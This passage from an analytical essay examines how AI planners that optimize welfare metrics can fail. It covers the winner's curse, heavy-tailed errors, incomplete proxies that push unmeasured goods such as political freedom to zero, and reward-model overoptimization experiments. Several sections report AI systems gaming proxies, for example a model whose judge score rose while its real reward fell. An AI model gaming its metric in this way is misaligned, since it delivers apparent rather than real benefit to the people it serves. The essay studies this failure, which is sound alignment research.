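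Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The planner starts with a prior distribution for how good policies of this kind usually are. It then specifies how accurate each estimate is, combines the two by Bayes' rule, and ranks the policies by the results. With a normal prior and normal errors, this amounts to applying the shrinkage formula to each policy separately. If all the errors are equally large, the ranking stays the same and the planner only promises less. Otherwise, the ranking can change. If true values have a standard deviation of 1, a policy that scores 3 with an error of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while one that scores 1.5 with an error of 0.5 shrinks to 1.2. This largely solves the problem in Yudkowsky's example of ten policies, in which the noisiest estimates won nine times in ten, provided that the planner knows which estimates are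 noisy.

Choosing the policy with the highest Bayesian estimate leads to no predictable disappointment if the prior is right, because each estimate is right on average over all the policies that could have produced the planner's survey result. An unbiased estimate is right on average for one policy over many possible surveys, but the planner has only one survey result and doesn't know the policy's true value. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post objected that these adjusted values are just another batch of estimates, so choosing the highest brings the problem back. The objection has some force if the prior is wrong. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, add that the Bayesian calculation is often infeasible.

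### Job training and neighbourhoods

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, tested whether the winner's curse explains a well-known policy failure. In the late 1980s an American trial called JOBSTART offered high-school dropouts training and help finding work at 13 sites. At 12 of them the effects on earnings were small and statistically insignificant. At the thirteenth, the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The US Department of Labor then launched a study of 12 other sites that tried to copy the San Jose programme. Participants there earned $1,135 less than the control group over the same period, a difference that could easily have been chance.

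The San Jose programme is unlikely to have come first by luck. In simulations based on the trial, the winning site typically looked nearly $2,000 better than it was. But when Andrews and colleagues corrected San Jose's actual estimate for this effect, it moved by no more than $3, because the site was so far ahead of the others. The centre had also done well in a separate trial with single mothers. The copies therefore failed for some other reason, perhaps because they lacked the original's close ties with local employers. Garrabrant's advice to measure the winner again would not have helped, since a second measurement had already confirmed that the San Jose programme worked in San Jose.

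Choosing neighbourhoods by estimated mobility can overstate the gain, because some rank highly by luck. A programme in Seattle helped families with housing vouchers move to areas where children from poor households had grown up to earn more. Andrews and colleagues made the same kind of choice in the 50 largest US commuting zones, picking the top third of census tracts by estimated mobility. The uncorrected estimates put the chosen tracts 12.25 percentile points of adult income above the tracts where voucher families lived. The paper's preferred correction lowers this to 10.27, so about a sixth of the apparent gain was luck.

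Estimates for individual tracts are much less certain. *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Microcredit and Economic Mobility* (2024) could not rule out a zero effect for most of the tracts that the Seattle programme chose. Both findings can be true because much of the error cancels in an average over many tracts. A planner can therefore have good grounds for favouring the group without being certain that any particular neighbourhood in it helps.

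Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inference for Losers* that the estimates in league tables are too high for highly ranked units and too low for low-ranked ones. If a planner sends extra money to the ten districts with the lowest life satisfaction, it should expect their scores to rise the next year even if the money does nothing.

The neighbourhood data also show a weakness in the usual Bayesian correction, which assumes that true values follow a normal distribution. In the simulations, ranges that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time contained it between less than 1 percent and just over 80 percent of the time, depending on the commuting zone. On average, the ranges missed more often where the normal curve fitted worse.

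### When very large errors are common

The reassuring result for normal errors depends on very large errors being extremely rare. Suppose one policy in 1,000 has an accounting mistake that adds 20 to its score, with everything else as before. Among 100 policies, there is a 90 percent chance of no such mistake, and the winner's true value averages about 1.6. Among 10,000, about ten will have the mistake, and one of those ten will win. Its true value averages only about 1.1, compared with 2.7 without the mistakes. The wider search makes people worse off, and a pilot with 100 policies would probably not have revealed the problem.

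El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove more general results of this kind in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They study how the correlation between metric and goal within the top fraction α of scores changes as α shrinks. They call it the weak Goodhart's law when the correlation falls to zero, which makes further selection useless, and the strong law when the correlation becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful.

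Which law applies depends on how quickly large errors become rare. With normal errors, the true value keeps rising as selection on the metric strengthens, while the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly. If the goal is limited to values between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, the true value rises and then levels off. If the error follows a power law, which makes huge errors much more common, the true value rises at first, then falls back to what a random choice would have given.

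A numerical example explains the drop. Suppose the planner accepts only scores of at least 10, and policies are worth between 0 and 1. A policy worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, while a policy worth 1 needs only 9. If errors follow a power law, those above a minimum exceed it on average by an amount proportional to that minimum. If that amount is half the minimum, the passing policies worth 0 will score 15 on average, and those worth 1 will score 14.5 (an average error of 13.5 plus their worth of 1). Among the policies that pass, a higher score is then a sign of a worse policy.

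El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive from this the rule of thumb that the planner should not select a fraction of the options much smaller than ε, the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. If ρ is the overall correlation between metric and goal, then ε = √(1/ρ² − 1). At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top 48 percent, and at 0.99 it is about the top 14 percent. Choosing the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995, which is hard to imagine for any welfare metric.

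The rule assumes a bounded goal and an error that is heavy-tailed and independent of it. Without those assumptions, much narrower selection can be safe. If the error is normal, the paper's formula makes a correlation of 0.99 safe down to about the top one in 50 billion. If both have heavy tails but the goal's is thicker, narrower selection makes the metric more reliable, because an extraordinary score then probably belongs to an extraordinarily good policy. Even when the error has the thicker tail, harm can appear well past the rule's limit. In one of the paper's examples, the rule sets the limit at the top one in 256, but harm appeared only at about one in 4 million. The 49 percent figure describes a bad case, and a ministry with ordinary survey data has no reason to adopt it as a limit.

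The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since how people report their lives may depend on how well they live. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. If both are normal and a is larger than b, policies that score above a high threshold m are truly worth about

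m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

When c = 0, this is the shrinkage formula again. The fraction falls if c is positive, as when people in thriving places also tend to exaggerate, and rises if c is negative, as when people judge their lives more strictly as their lives improve. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the fraction is 0.8 when c is zero, 0.71 when c is 0.25, and exactly 1 when c is −0.25. In every case the goal keeps rising with the metric even though their correlation among the top scores goes to zero, a pattern Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign.

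When errors are heavy-tailed, dependence between the error and the true value can make the outcome of selection much worse. The same paper constructs a case in which large errors go with low true values, and narrower selection pushes the goal to its minimum, not just back to the average. Surprisingly, it gets there faster when the error's tail is lighter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of welfare, yet selection makes the outcome worse without limit because the error has the thickest tails where welfare is lowest. These examples prove that such failures are possible, but they don't show how often real metrics behave this way.

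All of these theorems assume a planner that picks the option with the highest M. A planner that wanted G and understood the errors would correct for them. In the accident example, a score above 20 is almost certainly an accident, so such a planner would subtract 20 and lose almost nothing. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar case, in which a metric is always off by 10 in one direction or the other and a Bayesian estimate removes nearly all of the error. Heavy tails cause harm when the planner is told to maximize the metric itself, or when it doesn't know what the tails look like.

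*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can write down the goal for general-purpose AI, so nobody can know how the gap between goal and metric is distributed, especially in the tails, or find in advance the point where optimization turns harmful. This seems too sweeping for welfare metrics, because some of their errors are well understood.

### Which errors welfare metrics have

Sampling error in a life satisfaction survey is well understood. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 100 answers has a standard error of 0.2, as in the example of the districts, and the average of 10,000 has one of 0.02. Answers must fall between 0 and 10, so no single respondent can move a large average far, and the error of the average is close to normal.

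Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the respondents share. If people in one district read the scale generously, or the interviews there all took place in a sunny week, a million answers will be as biased as a hundred. A bias common to every district doesn't affect the choice between them, because it shifts all the scores equally. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 points and the districts' biases have a standard deviation of 0.1. Even with unlimited respondents, the planner should shrink its estimate of the winner's lead by a fifth.

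Capping the scale at 10 protects less than it seems to. The error is the metric minus the goal, M − G, so if M cannot exceed 10, the error can be very large only where G is terrible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make this point about any metric without a long upper tail, but they call it speculative because the error and the goal are then hardly independent and their theorems don't strictly apply. For life satisfaction, the dangerous case would be a place where lives are dreadful and people still answer 9. Such places may be too rare to matter among 200 ordinary districts, but a planner searching widely for high scores could find them.

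GDP has no ceiling, and it can jump for reasons that have little to do with how people live. Ireland's GDP growth for 2015 was first reported as 7.8 percent, according to an answer in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2016). In July 2016 the statistical office raised that figure to 26.3 percent. The OECD (2016) explained that several large multinationals had moved their intellectual property to Ireland, largely because of its low corporation tax. Income from that property then counted as Irish production, even where contractors abroad made the goods. Households' real disposable income rose by 4.6 percent.

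The OECD defended Ireland's 2015 GDP growth figure of about 26 percent as a correct application of the accounting rules. GDP is meant to measure production, so the figure was an error only for someone who used GDP as a welfare metric. A planner that ranked 2015 economic policies by growth alone would have put Ireland first, and shrinking the figure by half would still have left it at about 13 percent.

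The distortion has continued. Irish GDP fell by 12.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026 while gross national product rose by 1.5 percent (The Irish Times, *GDP shrank 12.1% in the first quarter, official data shows*, 2026). A month later the estimated fall was 7.1 percent (The Irish Times, *Irish economy contracts by 7.1% in first quarter as export surge unwinds*, 2026). In the second quarter GDP rose by 10.2 percent while the domestic economy contracted (Claffey, *Domestic economy grows 3.1% in first six months of the year*, 2026).

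A small number of firms caused most of the 2015 revision. Where a few firms are that large, a single relocation can outweigh everything else that happened in a year, which is roughly how heavy tails arise. However, one country isn't enough to establish the shape of a distribution.

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several metrics to make the result more robust, but how much this helps depends on how they are combined. In current prices, Irish GDP rose by 32.4 percent in 2015, net national income by 6.4 percent and household disposable income by 5.3 percent. The average of the three is 14.7 percent, which still reflects much of the accounting jump, while the median is 6.4 percent.

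### More data or a wider search

A more capable planner might use its resources to measure each policy better or to try more policies. The table compares these two uses. It assumes that true values have a standard deviation of 1 and that errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for any policy that gets 100 interviews. It ignores the upper limit of the scale.

| Policies | Interviews per policy | Winner's score | True value | Disappointment |
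|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 38.7 | 0.4 | 38.3 |

With a hundred times as many interviews, the planner does slightly better by trying more policies than by measuring the original 100 policies more accurately. But its forecasts are far worse when it tries more policies. If it does so without extra interviews, the true value of the policy it chooses falls from 1.8 to 0.4. So even with well-behaved errors, a wider search can do harm if it leaves fewer interviews for each policy.

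More data has no comparable danger, but it may not help enough. Andrews and colleagues point out that no sample is large enough to remove the winner's curse in every case, because some options may be so close together that luck still decides between them. These close calls do little harm, since the runner-up was nearly as good. Heavy-tailed errors are harder to deal with. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, a planner that moves from the top 1 percent to the top 0.01 percent has to cut the standard deviation of its errors a hundredfold. Extra interviews can reduce sampling error that much, but the heavy tails come from other errors, such as those caused by a relocated patent, which interviews can't reduce.

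An AI planner that forecasts the effects of policies instead of trying them out can consider many more policies at little extra expense, while new interviews cost as much as before. Its search is therefore likely to grow faster than its data. If a million simulations share the same wrong assumption about how people respond to unemployment benefits, the search will favour the policies whose scores that assumption inflates most. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suspect that errors become heavy-tailed when a system changes the people it acts on, as in their simulation of users whose preferences shift with what they see.

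Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, describe the same problem in policies that software learns from data, where the predicted improvements often fail to appear in later evaluation. Their method chooses policies partly by how likely the improvement is to pass a significance test on data that the search has not used. However, reserving data for checking leaves the planner with less information when it chooses. In Andrews and colleagues' simulation of JOBSTART, reserving half the data reduced the average benefit of the chosen site by more than a quarter.

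## Extreme conditions: when the metric no longer tracks welfare

More data would not have corrected the planner's mistake about the remote settlement with an average rating of 9.7. The residents really did give those answers, so interviewing them every week would only make the planner more certain that it should copy the settlement. A planner might encounter such a case of extremal Goodhart by bad luck, but it would be more worrying if pursuing a metric hard generally led to one.

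### A metric that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that limited resources are enough to cause the problem. In its model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people want more of each. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost function that rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. People tell a machine to maximize a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

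According to their first theorem, if this process settles, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its floor. Suppose the process has settled with some omitted attribute still above its floor. Even with no aim of reducing that attribute, the machine could raise the proxy by lowering it a little and spending the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, so the process had not settled.

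The paper's example is a video site whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. True value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers can measure only revenue and engagement and maximize their sum, the site ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the simulation, true value rose at first, levelled off, then fell, eventually dropping below its starting point whichever two attributes the proxy contained.

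Their second theorem gives the condition, called compactness, under which the damage has no limit. Compactness means that, for any level of value u, moving far enough in any direction from an affordable state worth at least u makes the state either unaffordable or worth less than u, ignoring the floors. This condition holds if and only if, for every u and every incomplete proxy, maximizing the proxy eventually pushes value to u or lower, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Compactness usually holds because of diminishing returns. If each further unit of an attribute is worth less and less relative to its cost, trades that were worthwhile at first eventually become bad ones.

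### Reported satisfaction against political freedom

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, applies this model to proxies in general, with GDP as one example, and works through a case with two goods. Let x be reported satisfaction and y an unmeasured good such as political freedom. (Neth's own pair is happiness and beauty.) True value is x + y, neither good can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

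2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each further unit of either good takes twice as many resources as the one before. In the best feasible state, both goods are at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A planner that maximizes x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and freedom at zero.

If a society starts at (3, 3), its value therefore falls from 6 to 4.25. The table shows one possible route, in which the planner uses up idle resources first and gives up freedom only when it has to.

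| Reported satisfaction (x) | Political freedom (y) | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The metric improves at every step, but most of the harm comes at the end, when raising satisfaction by the last quarter of a point reduces freedom by two points.

A society that starts at (2, 2) reaches the same endpoint, but for this society it is a slight improvement, from 4 to 4.25. On the same kind of route, it passes through (4, 2), worth 6, and then loses most of the gain. An evaluator who compared only the first and last years would call the policy a success.

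The analysis so far assumes that satisfaction reports leave out freedom entirely. They probably don't, since people who lose their political freedom may well become less satisfied with their lives. Suppose the planner maximizes x + w × y, where w is the share of its proper weight that freedom gets in people's answers. If society starts at (3, 3), a weight of 0.1 still leaves it worse off, with welfare falling from 6 to about 5.05. At a weight of one quarter, the planner stops at (4, 2), where welfare is still 6. At one half, welfare rises to 6.47, close to the best possible. In this example, a metric that gives a good too little weight does far less damage than one that omits it.

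### Too weak and too strong

Neth's first objection to compactness as an explanation of why proxies fail is that it is too weak. The example satisfies compactness, yet the society that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off, because the planner cannot reduce freedom below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem guarantees disaster only where floors are low enough, and real floors may not be that low.

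The second is that compactness is too strong, since it rules out any measure of value with a lower limit, including any on which there is a worst possible life and so a worst possible society. But passing x + y through an S-shaped curve gives value in the example a lower limit without changing how the states rank. The planner still sacrifices all the freedom, and people starting at (3, 3) still regret it.

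Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted good is above its floor. The planner then cannot reach the best state by maximizing the metric, though it may still improve on the present. The stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, holds if some omitted good is above its floor today and every feasible state with that good at its floor is worse than today. Maximizing the metric must then eventually make things worse than they are now.

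In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever society starts. Actual Balance fails at (2, 2) but holds at (3, 3), because no state without freedom is worth more than 4.25. Actual Balance seems a better guide for a welfare planner than compactness, because citizens can discuss whether any gain in reported satisfaction would make up for losing all political freedom. Somebody in a prosperous democracy might say no, while somebody in a very poor one might hesitate. In a country that has no political freedom to lose, Actual Balance cannot be met through that good, but it might be met through another, such as clean air.

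Neither condition holds automatically. In another of Neth's examples, resources limit x + y to 5, true value is x + 2y and the metric is y. Spending everything on y then maximizes both the metric and true value, even though the metric ignores x. Neth also points out that his results concern only the long run. They don't show how far a planner can go before the trades start to lower true value.

### A theorem about very capable planners

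In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a metric would have to contain for a very capable agent to optimize it safely. Their agent knows how its environment works and picks whichever policy scores highest on a fixed metric. The metric depends only on outcomes, as average life satisfaction does, and not on how they are reached.

They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between two baselines. The upper baseline is what the best policy would achieve if chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences, which is roughly the value of a useless but harmless machine. The lower baseline is what results when a capable agent maximizes an arbitrary goal. The danger in their model therefore comes from competence, since a robot with random controls falls over, but a superintelligent robot with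 a random goal may rebuild the world to suit that goal.

To avoid catastrophe, the metric must contain at least this much information about people's true preferences, measured in bits:

I ≥ D / p.

Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments the designer thinks possible. D measures how far the safety threshold is from what arbitrary goals produce, and it grows as good outcomes become rarer. Formally, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one for the threshold and one for the lower baseline plus half a standard deviation. Dividing by p accounts for the designer not knowing which outcomes will be possible. If only one outcome in a thousand is attainable, the metric has to rank about a thousand good outcomes correctly before the agent can expect to reach one.

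How alarming this is depends on the numbers. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where the best outcome scores 1, arbitrary goals produce 0.001, and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, and the metric needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, about as much as the text of a novel. The paper suggests that describing a single outcome for an AI system that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. That would be hopeless, but D would reach terabytes only if good outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

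The least plausible assumption for a welfare metric is that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. If that were true, we could infer nothing about 5 percent unemployment from knowing that 4 percent is better than 10 percent. Marklund and colleagues recognize this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups, all outcomes within a group are equally good, and the values of different groups are unrelated. The formula stays the same, except that p now refers to groups. They argue that p may remain tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This argument works less well for public policy. If one group contains every society much like the present one, and the planner can almost always keep society that way, p is close to 1 and the minimum falls from 4 million bits to 4 bits.

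A low minimum information requirement doesn't make a metric safe, because the theorem gives only the least information that could be enough. The metric must still rank the present above every strange society a planner could reach, but average life satisfaction would rank the settlement with the 9.7 average above almost everywhere else.

Two further assumptions limit where the result applies. The first is that the metric never changes, although governments can revise theirs. The second is that the agent can carry out any policy it thinks of, whereas a finance ministry controls only a few taxes and budgets. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a suitable metric containing very little information can do some good if the agent is weak enough.

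### Proxies that err on the safe side

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that true value normally falls when a proxy is maximized. In *The reverse Goodhart problem* he separates two claims that are often conflated. The first is that maximizing a proxy never does better than maximizing the goal itself, which is true by definition. The second is that the goal will eventually fall, which is false for some pairs of proxy and goal. Suppose a proxy U and a goal V are about equal under ordinary conditions, but hard pursuit of U raises it to 20 while V drops to 5. A new goal, V′ = 2U − V, is also about equal to U under ordinary conditions, but it rises to 35 when U is pursued hard.

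Commenters replied that this goal is contrived. If U is GDP and V is human flourishing, V′ is twice GDP minus human flourishing, which nobody wants. One commenter put the burden of proof on those who expect the correlation to last, arguing that two quantities that moved together in the past need a separate reason to keep doing so under conditions nobody has seen. In this commenter's view, there is no such reason for GDP and flourishing, so we should expect them to diverge by default.

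In Armstrong's more natural example, the goal is average welfare and the metric is the welfare of the worst-off person. An average can never be lower than the minimum, so a planner that raises that minimum from 3 to 7 guarantees an average of at least 7, a kind of guarantee that no ordinary metric offers.

The guarantee still allows average welfare to fall while the metric rises. If half the population is at 3 and half at 9, the average is 6. A policy that puts everybody at 5 raises the metric by 2 and lowers the average by 1. The average is certain to exceed its starting value only once the worst-off person is above 6, and limited resources may prevent the planner from reaching that point.

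The guarantee also concerns welfare itself, whereas a real planner would have to use reports. The lowest reported satisfaction still omits whatever the reports omit, and the lowest of many noisy answers is probably partly due to error. Armstrong's example shows that not every proxy must eventually do harm. But to use it, the planner needs an accurate measure of each person's welfare, and with that it could maximize the average directly.

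### Experiments with a widening search

The best measurements of how true value changes under optimization come from training chatbots. Companies build a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and train the chatbot to score highly on it. Like a welfare metric, the reward model is a convenient substitute that works best on cases similar to those it was built from. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that strong optimization moves a system towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, and that superficial signs of quality dominate the scores of these answers.

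Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of overoptimization. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

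The true score rose and then fell. When the researchers picked the best of n answers, it followed

R = d × (α − β × d),

where d is a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the system's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α / 2β. The formula came from searches of up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted what happened at 60,000. This sixtyfold increase takes d only from about 2.4 to 3.2, because each further step needs many more samples.

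Well-behaved random error could not have caused the fall, because under the shrinkage formula a higher score always means a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher and continues to do so after extra length has stopped helping.

Larger reward models and more data to train them made the fall less severe. The size of the system producing the answers had little effect on it. A system with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the reward model overrated its answers by almost the same amount. The comparison covers only two sizes, both tiny by current standards, so it is weak evidence that a more capable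 planner does no additional harm.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments, including traffic control and pandemic policy, and trained agents of different capability on each. The true reward fell as agents became more capable with five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at some level of capability, so a trial with a weaker agent would have given no warning.

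Their three kinds of fault have counterparts in welfare metrics. A proxy can give the right considerations the wrong weights, as an index with equal weights for health and schooling might. It can measure a concept by something different, such as living standards by income. Or it can cover too narrow a domain, as a survey does when it leaves out prisoners. The agents in these environments acted on a simulated world over time, which is closer to governing than choosing among finished answers. That may explain why capability mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

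Results from 2026 show that the fall is real but depends on the setting. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched by computer for short programs that turn given inputs into given outputs, a task where running a program shows exactly how good it is. The proxy was a crude score based only on which instructions a program contained and how long it was. With one random program per task, true quality averaged 0.08 out of 1. When the program with the highest proxy score was chosen from increasingly large pools, true quality peaked at around 512 candidates and dropped to 0.10 at 2,048, while the proxy score kept rising. Selecting programs by running them reached a true quality of 0.83. Even after the drop, the program chosen by proxy was slightly better than a random one, much as the society that started at (2, 2) still came out ahead.

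The collapse did not recur in a larger replication, which had about 10 billion possible programs instead of some 46,000. True quality levelled off under a crude judge, at 0.19 with 256 candidates and 0.18 with 4,096, but kept rising under a better judge, from 0.06 to 0.36. In the larger space, 4,096 candidates may have been too few to reach the extremes, or the collapse may happen only in small problems. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) also finds conditions under which choosing from more candidates keeps helping. But when Reddy M and Karmakar trained a language model by reinforcement learning against a fixed learned judge, the model's score from the judge rose while the reward from running its programs fell by 90 percent.

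Better data pushes the peak upwards, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers per question. They prove that the gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the distance that optimization may move the system, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. In the experiments the best achievable gain did grow roughly with the square root of log M, although for the smallest models log M itself fitted almost as well. Five hundred times as many comparisons raise that square root by only about 40 percent. The formula also implies that the number of candidates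 should grow roughly in line with the number of comparisons. A planner whose search outgrows its evidence about what people value gains nothing further and risks passing the peak.

### Income beyond the data and a scale that stops at 10

Suppose a planner finds that average life satisfaction rises by half a point whenever income per head doubles, and that the richest country in its data has an income of $80,000 per head and average satisfaction of 7.5. (The figures are illustrative.) The planner extrapolates that five more doublings, to about $2.6 million per head, would bring average satisfaction to 10.

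No country has ever been near that income, so the data cannot support the forecast. A second curve, identical up to $80,000 and flat above that, fits every observation equally well and predicts 7.5. If people had to give up much of their free time and clean air to reach $2.6 million per head, the sacrifice might be justified under the first curve but never under the second. More precise surveys of existing countries would not distinguish the curves. Manheim and Garrabrant call this problem model insufficiency, and it becomes more serious the further the planner moves from the incomes in its data.

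Income is also mostly a means, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how a small mistake about means can have large effects. In its example, an agent can stay at a useful intermediate stage or move on to the real goal, after which it returns to an ordinary state for a long time. If the proxy gives even a modest reward for the intermediate stage, staying there can yield more reward on average than pursuing the goal. A planner told to value national income slightly for its own sake might likewise keep investing and put off the consumption that the investment was meant to support.

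The first curve has to break down soon after $2.6 million in any case, because one more doubling predicts an average of 10.5 on a scale that ends at 10. The ceiling matters long before the average reaches it, as soon as many individuals answer 10. If lives keep getting better, the error is on Armstrong's safe side, but if resources are limited, the ceiling can lead to harm. Suppose half the population answers 10 but would answer 13 if the scale allowed it, while the other half answers 6. The recorded average is 8 and the true one 9.5. A policy that takes 3 points from the first group to give 1 point to the second raises the recorded average to 8.5 and lowers the true one to 8.5. The planner sees no loss because the first group still answers 10.

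The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a general form of this problem, in which a simple score gives the same value to very different behaviour. A planner that can raise everyone's answer to 10 has no reason to prefer a free and healthy population to one that answers 10 because it has never known anything better, so it will presumably produce whichever is easier.

### Finding extremes and reaching them

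A more capable planner is better at finding extreme options, but it can bring about only those within its control. If Neth's society again starts at (3, 3) and independent courts prevent any reduction in freedom, a capable planner uses the idle resources to raise satisfaction to 3.58, which raises welfare to 6.58. If the same planner has the power to abolish freedom, welfare falls to 4.25. A less capable planner with that power might never work out how to turn the last of the freedom into satisfaction. If it stops at (4, 2), welfare is the same as at the start.

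In this example, then, capability does harm when combined with control but is otherwise mostly useful. An adviser that only compares existing societies can still recommend the wrong one, but its recommendations are limited to conditions that somebody already lives in, and a government has to act on them before anyone else is affected. Neth agrees that a lack of control might prevent proxies from failing but thinks it unwise to rely on this, since outside events can also push a society into conditions where the metric no longer tracks welfare.

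The harm also depends on whether added capability goes into the planner's search or into the metric. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a larger reward model, which served as the metric, reduced the harm. A government could likewise use an AI system to learn what its satisfaction survey leaves out before anyone maximizes the survey's scores.

A capable planner may also make society richer. Neth's example excludes this by fixing the limit at 20. If the limit rises above 65, even the state with no freedom is worth more than the original 6, because when x and y are added, enough satisfaction can make up for any loss of freedom. Anyone who rejects that trade should not calculate true value by adding x and y. If true value is x times y, a society without freedom is worth nothing, however rich the planner makes it.

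## Causes: improving lives or only improving the measurement

Neth's planner already knows how to turn freedom into satisfaction, but a real planner has to find out what makes people's lives better. It may misunderstand the causes of welfare and increase something that is only correlated with a good life, or it may understand the causes well and manipulate the metric anyway because that is easier. Both failures are causal Goodhart. As a planner becomes more capable, its better knowledge of causes corrects mistakes about welfare but also makes manipulation easier.

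### Paying women to give birth in clinics

In April 2005 the Indian government launched Janani Suraksha Yojana (JSY) to reduce deaths among mothers and newborns. The programme focused on states where few women gave birth in hospitals or clinics. Rural women there who gave birth in a government facility received 1,400 rupees (about $32), roughly 28 times a casual labourer's daily wage, and community health workers earned 600 rupees for each woman they brought in. Births in health facilities were a sensible proxy for saving lives because, according to *Incentivizing Demand for Supply-Constrained Care* (Andrew and Vera-Hernández, 2020), simple medical procedures can prevent most deaths from childbirth.

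The proxy improved quickly, with home births in those states falling from 80 percent in 2005 to 40 percent in 2011. Some of that fall would probably have happened without the programme. Andrew and Vera-Hernández used differences in when districts started the programme to estimate that it raised the share of births in health facilities by about 8 percentage points in its first two years or so.

Researchers disagree about whether fewer babies died. The first national evaluation (Lim and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2010) estimated that the programme prevented about 2.3 newborn deaths per 1,000 live births. *Financial incentives in health* (Powell-Jackson, Mazumdar and Mills, 2015) found no strong evidence of any reduction. Andrew and Vera-Hernández found that stillbirths and deaths in the first week rose by 0.9 percentage points, from about 3.7 to 4.6 percent of births, in districts whose hospitals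 had few beds, doctors and nurses for their population. They found no change in better-equipped districts.

These estimates differ mainly because the researchers compared different things. Lim and colleagues relied largely on matching women who had received the payment with similar women who had not. But a woman received the payment because she gave birth in a facility, so the comparison also includes the effects of whatever else brought her there.

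A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose half of all births are to well-off women, who have 80 percent of their births in clinics and lose 2 percent of their babies. The other half are to poor women, who have 20 percent in clinics and lose 5 percent. Suppose also that the place of birth has no effect on any baby's survival. Then 2.6 percent of babies born in clinics die, against 4.4 percent of those born at home. A planner that moves every birth into a clinic will expect the overall death rate to fall from 3.5 to 2.6 percent, but it will stay at 3.5.

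Statisticians write the two quantities differently. E[deaths | clinic] is the average among births in clinics, and E[deaths | do(clinic)] is the average that would result if somebody moved births there. Matching women by wealth would make the two equal in this example, but it would not correct for differences the survey did not record, such as how much a family trusted doctors.

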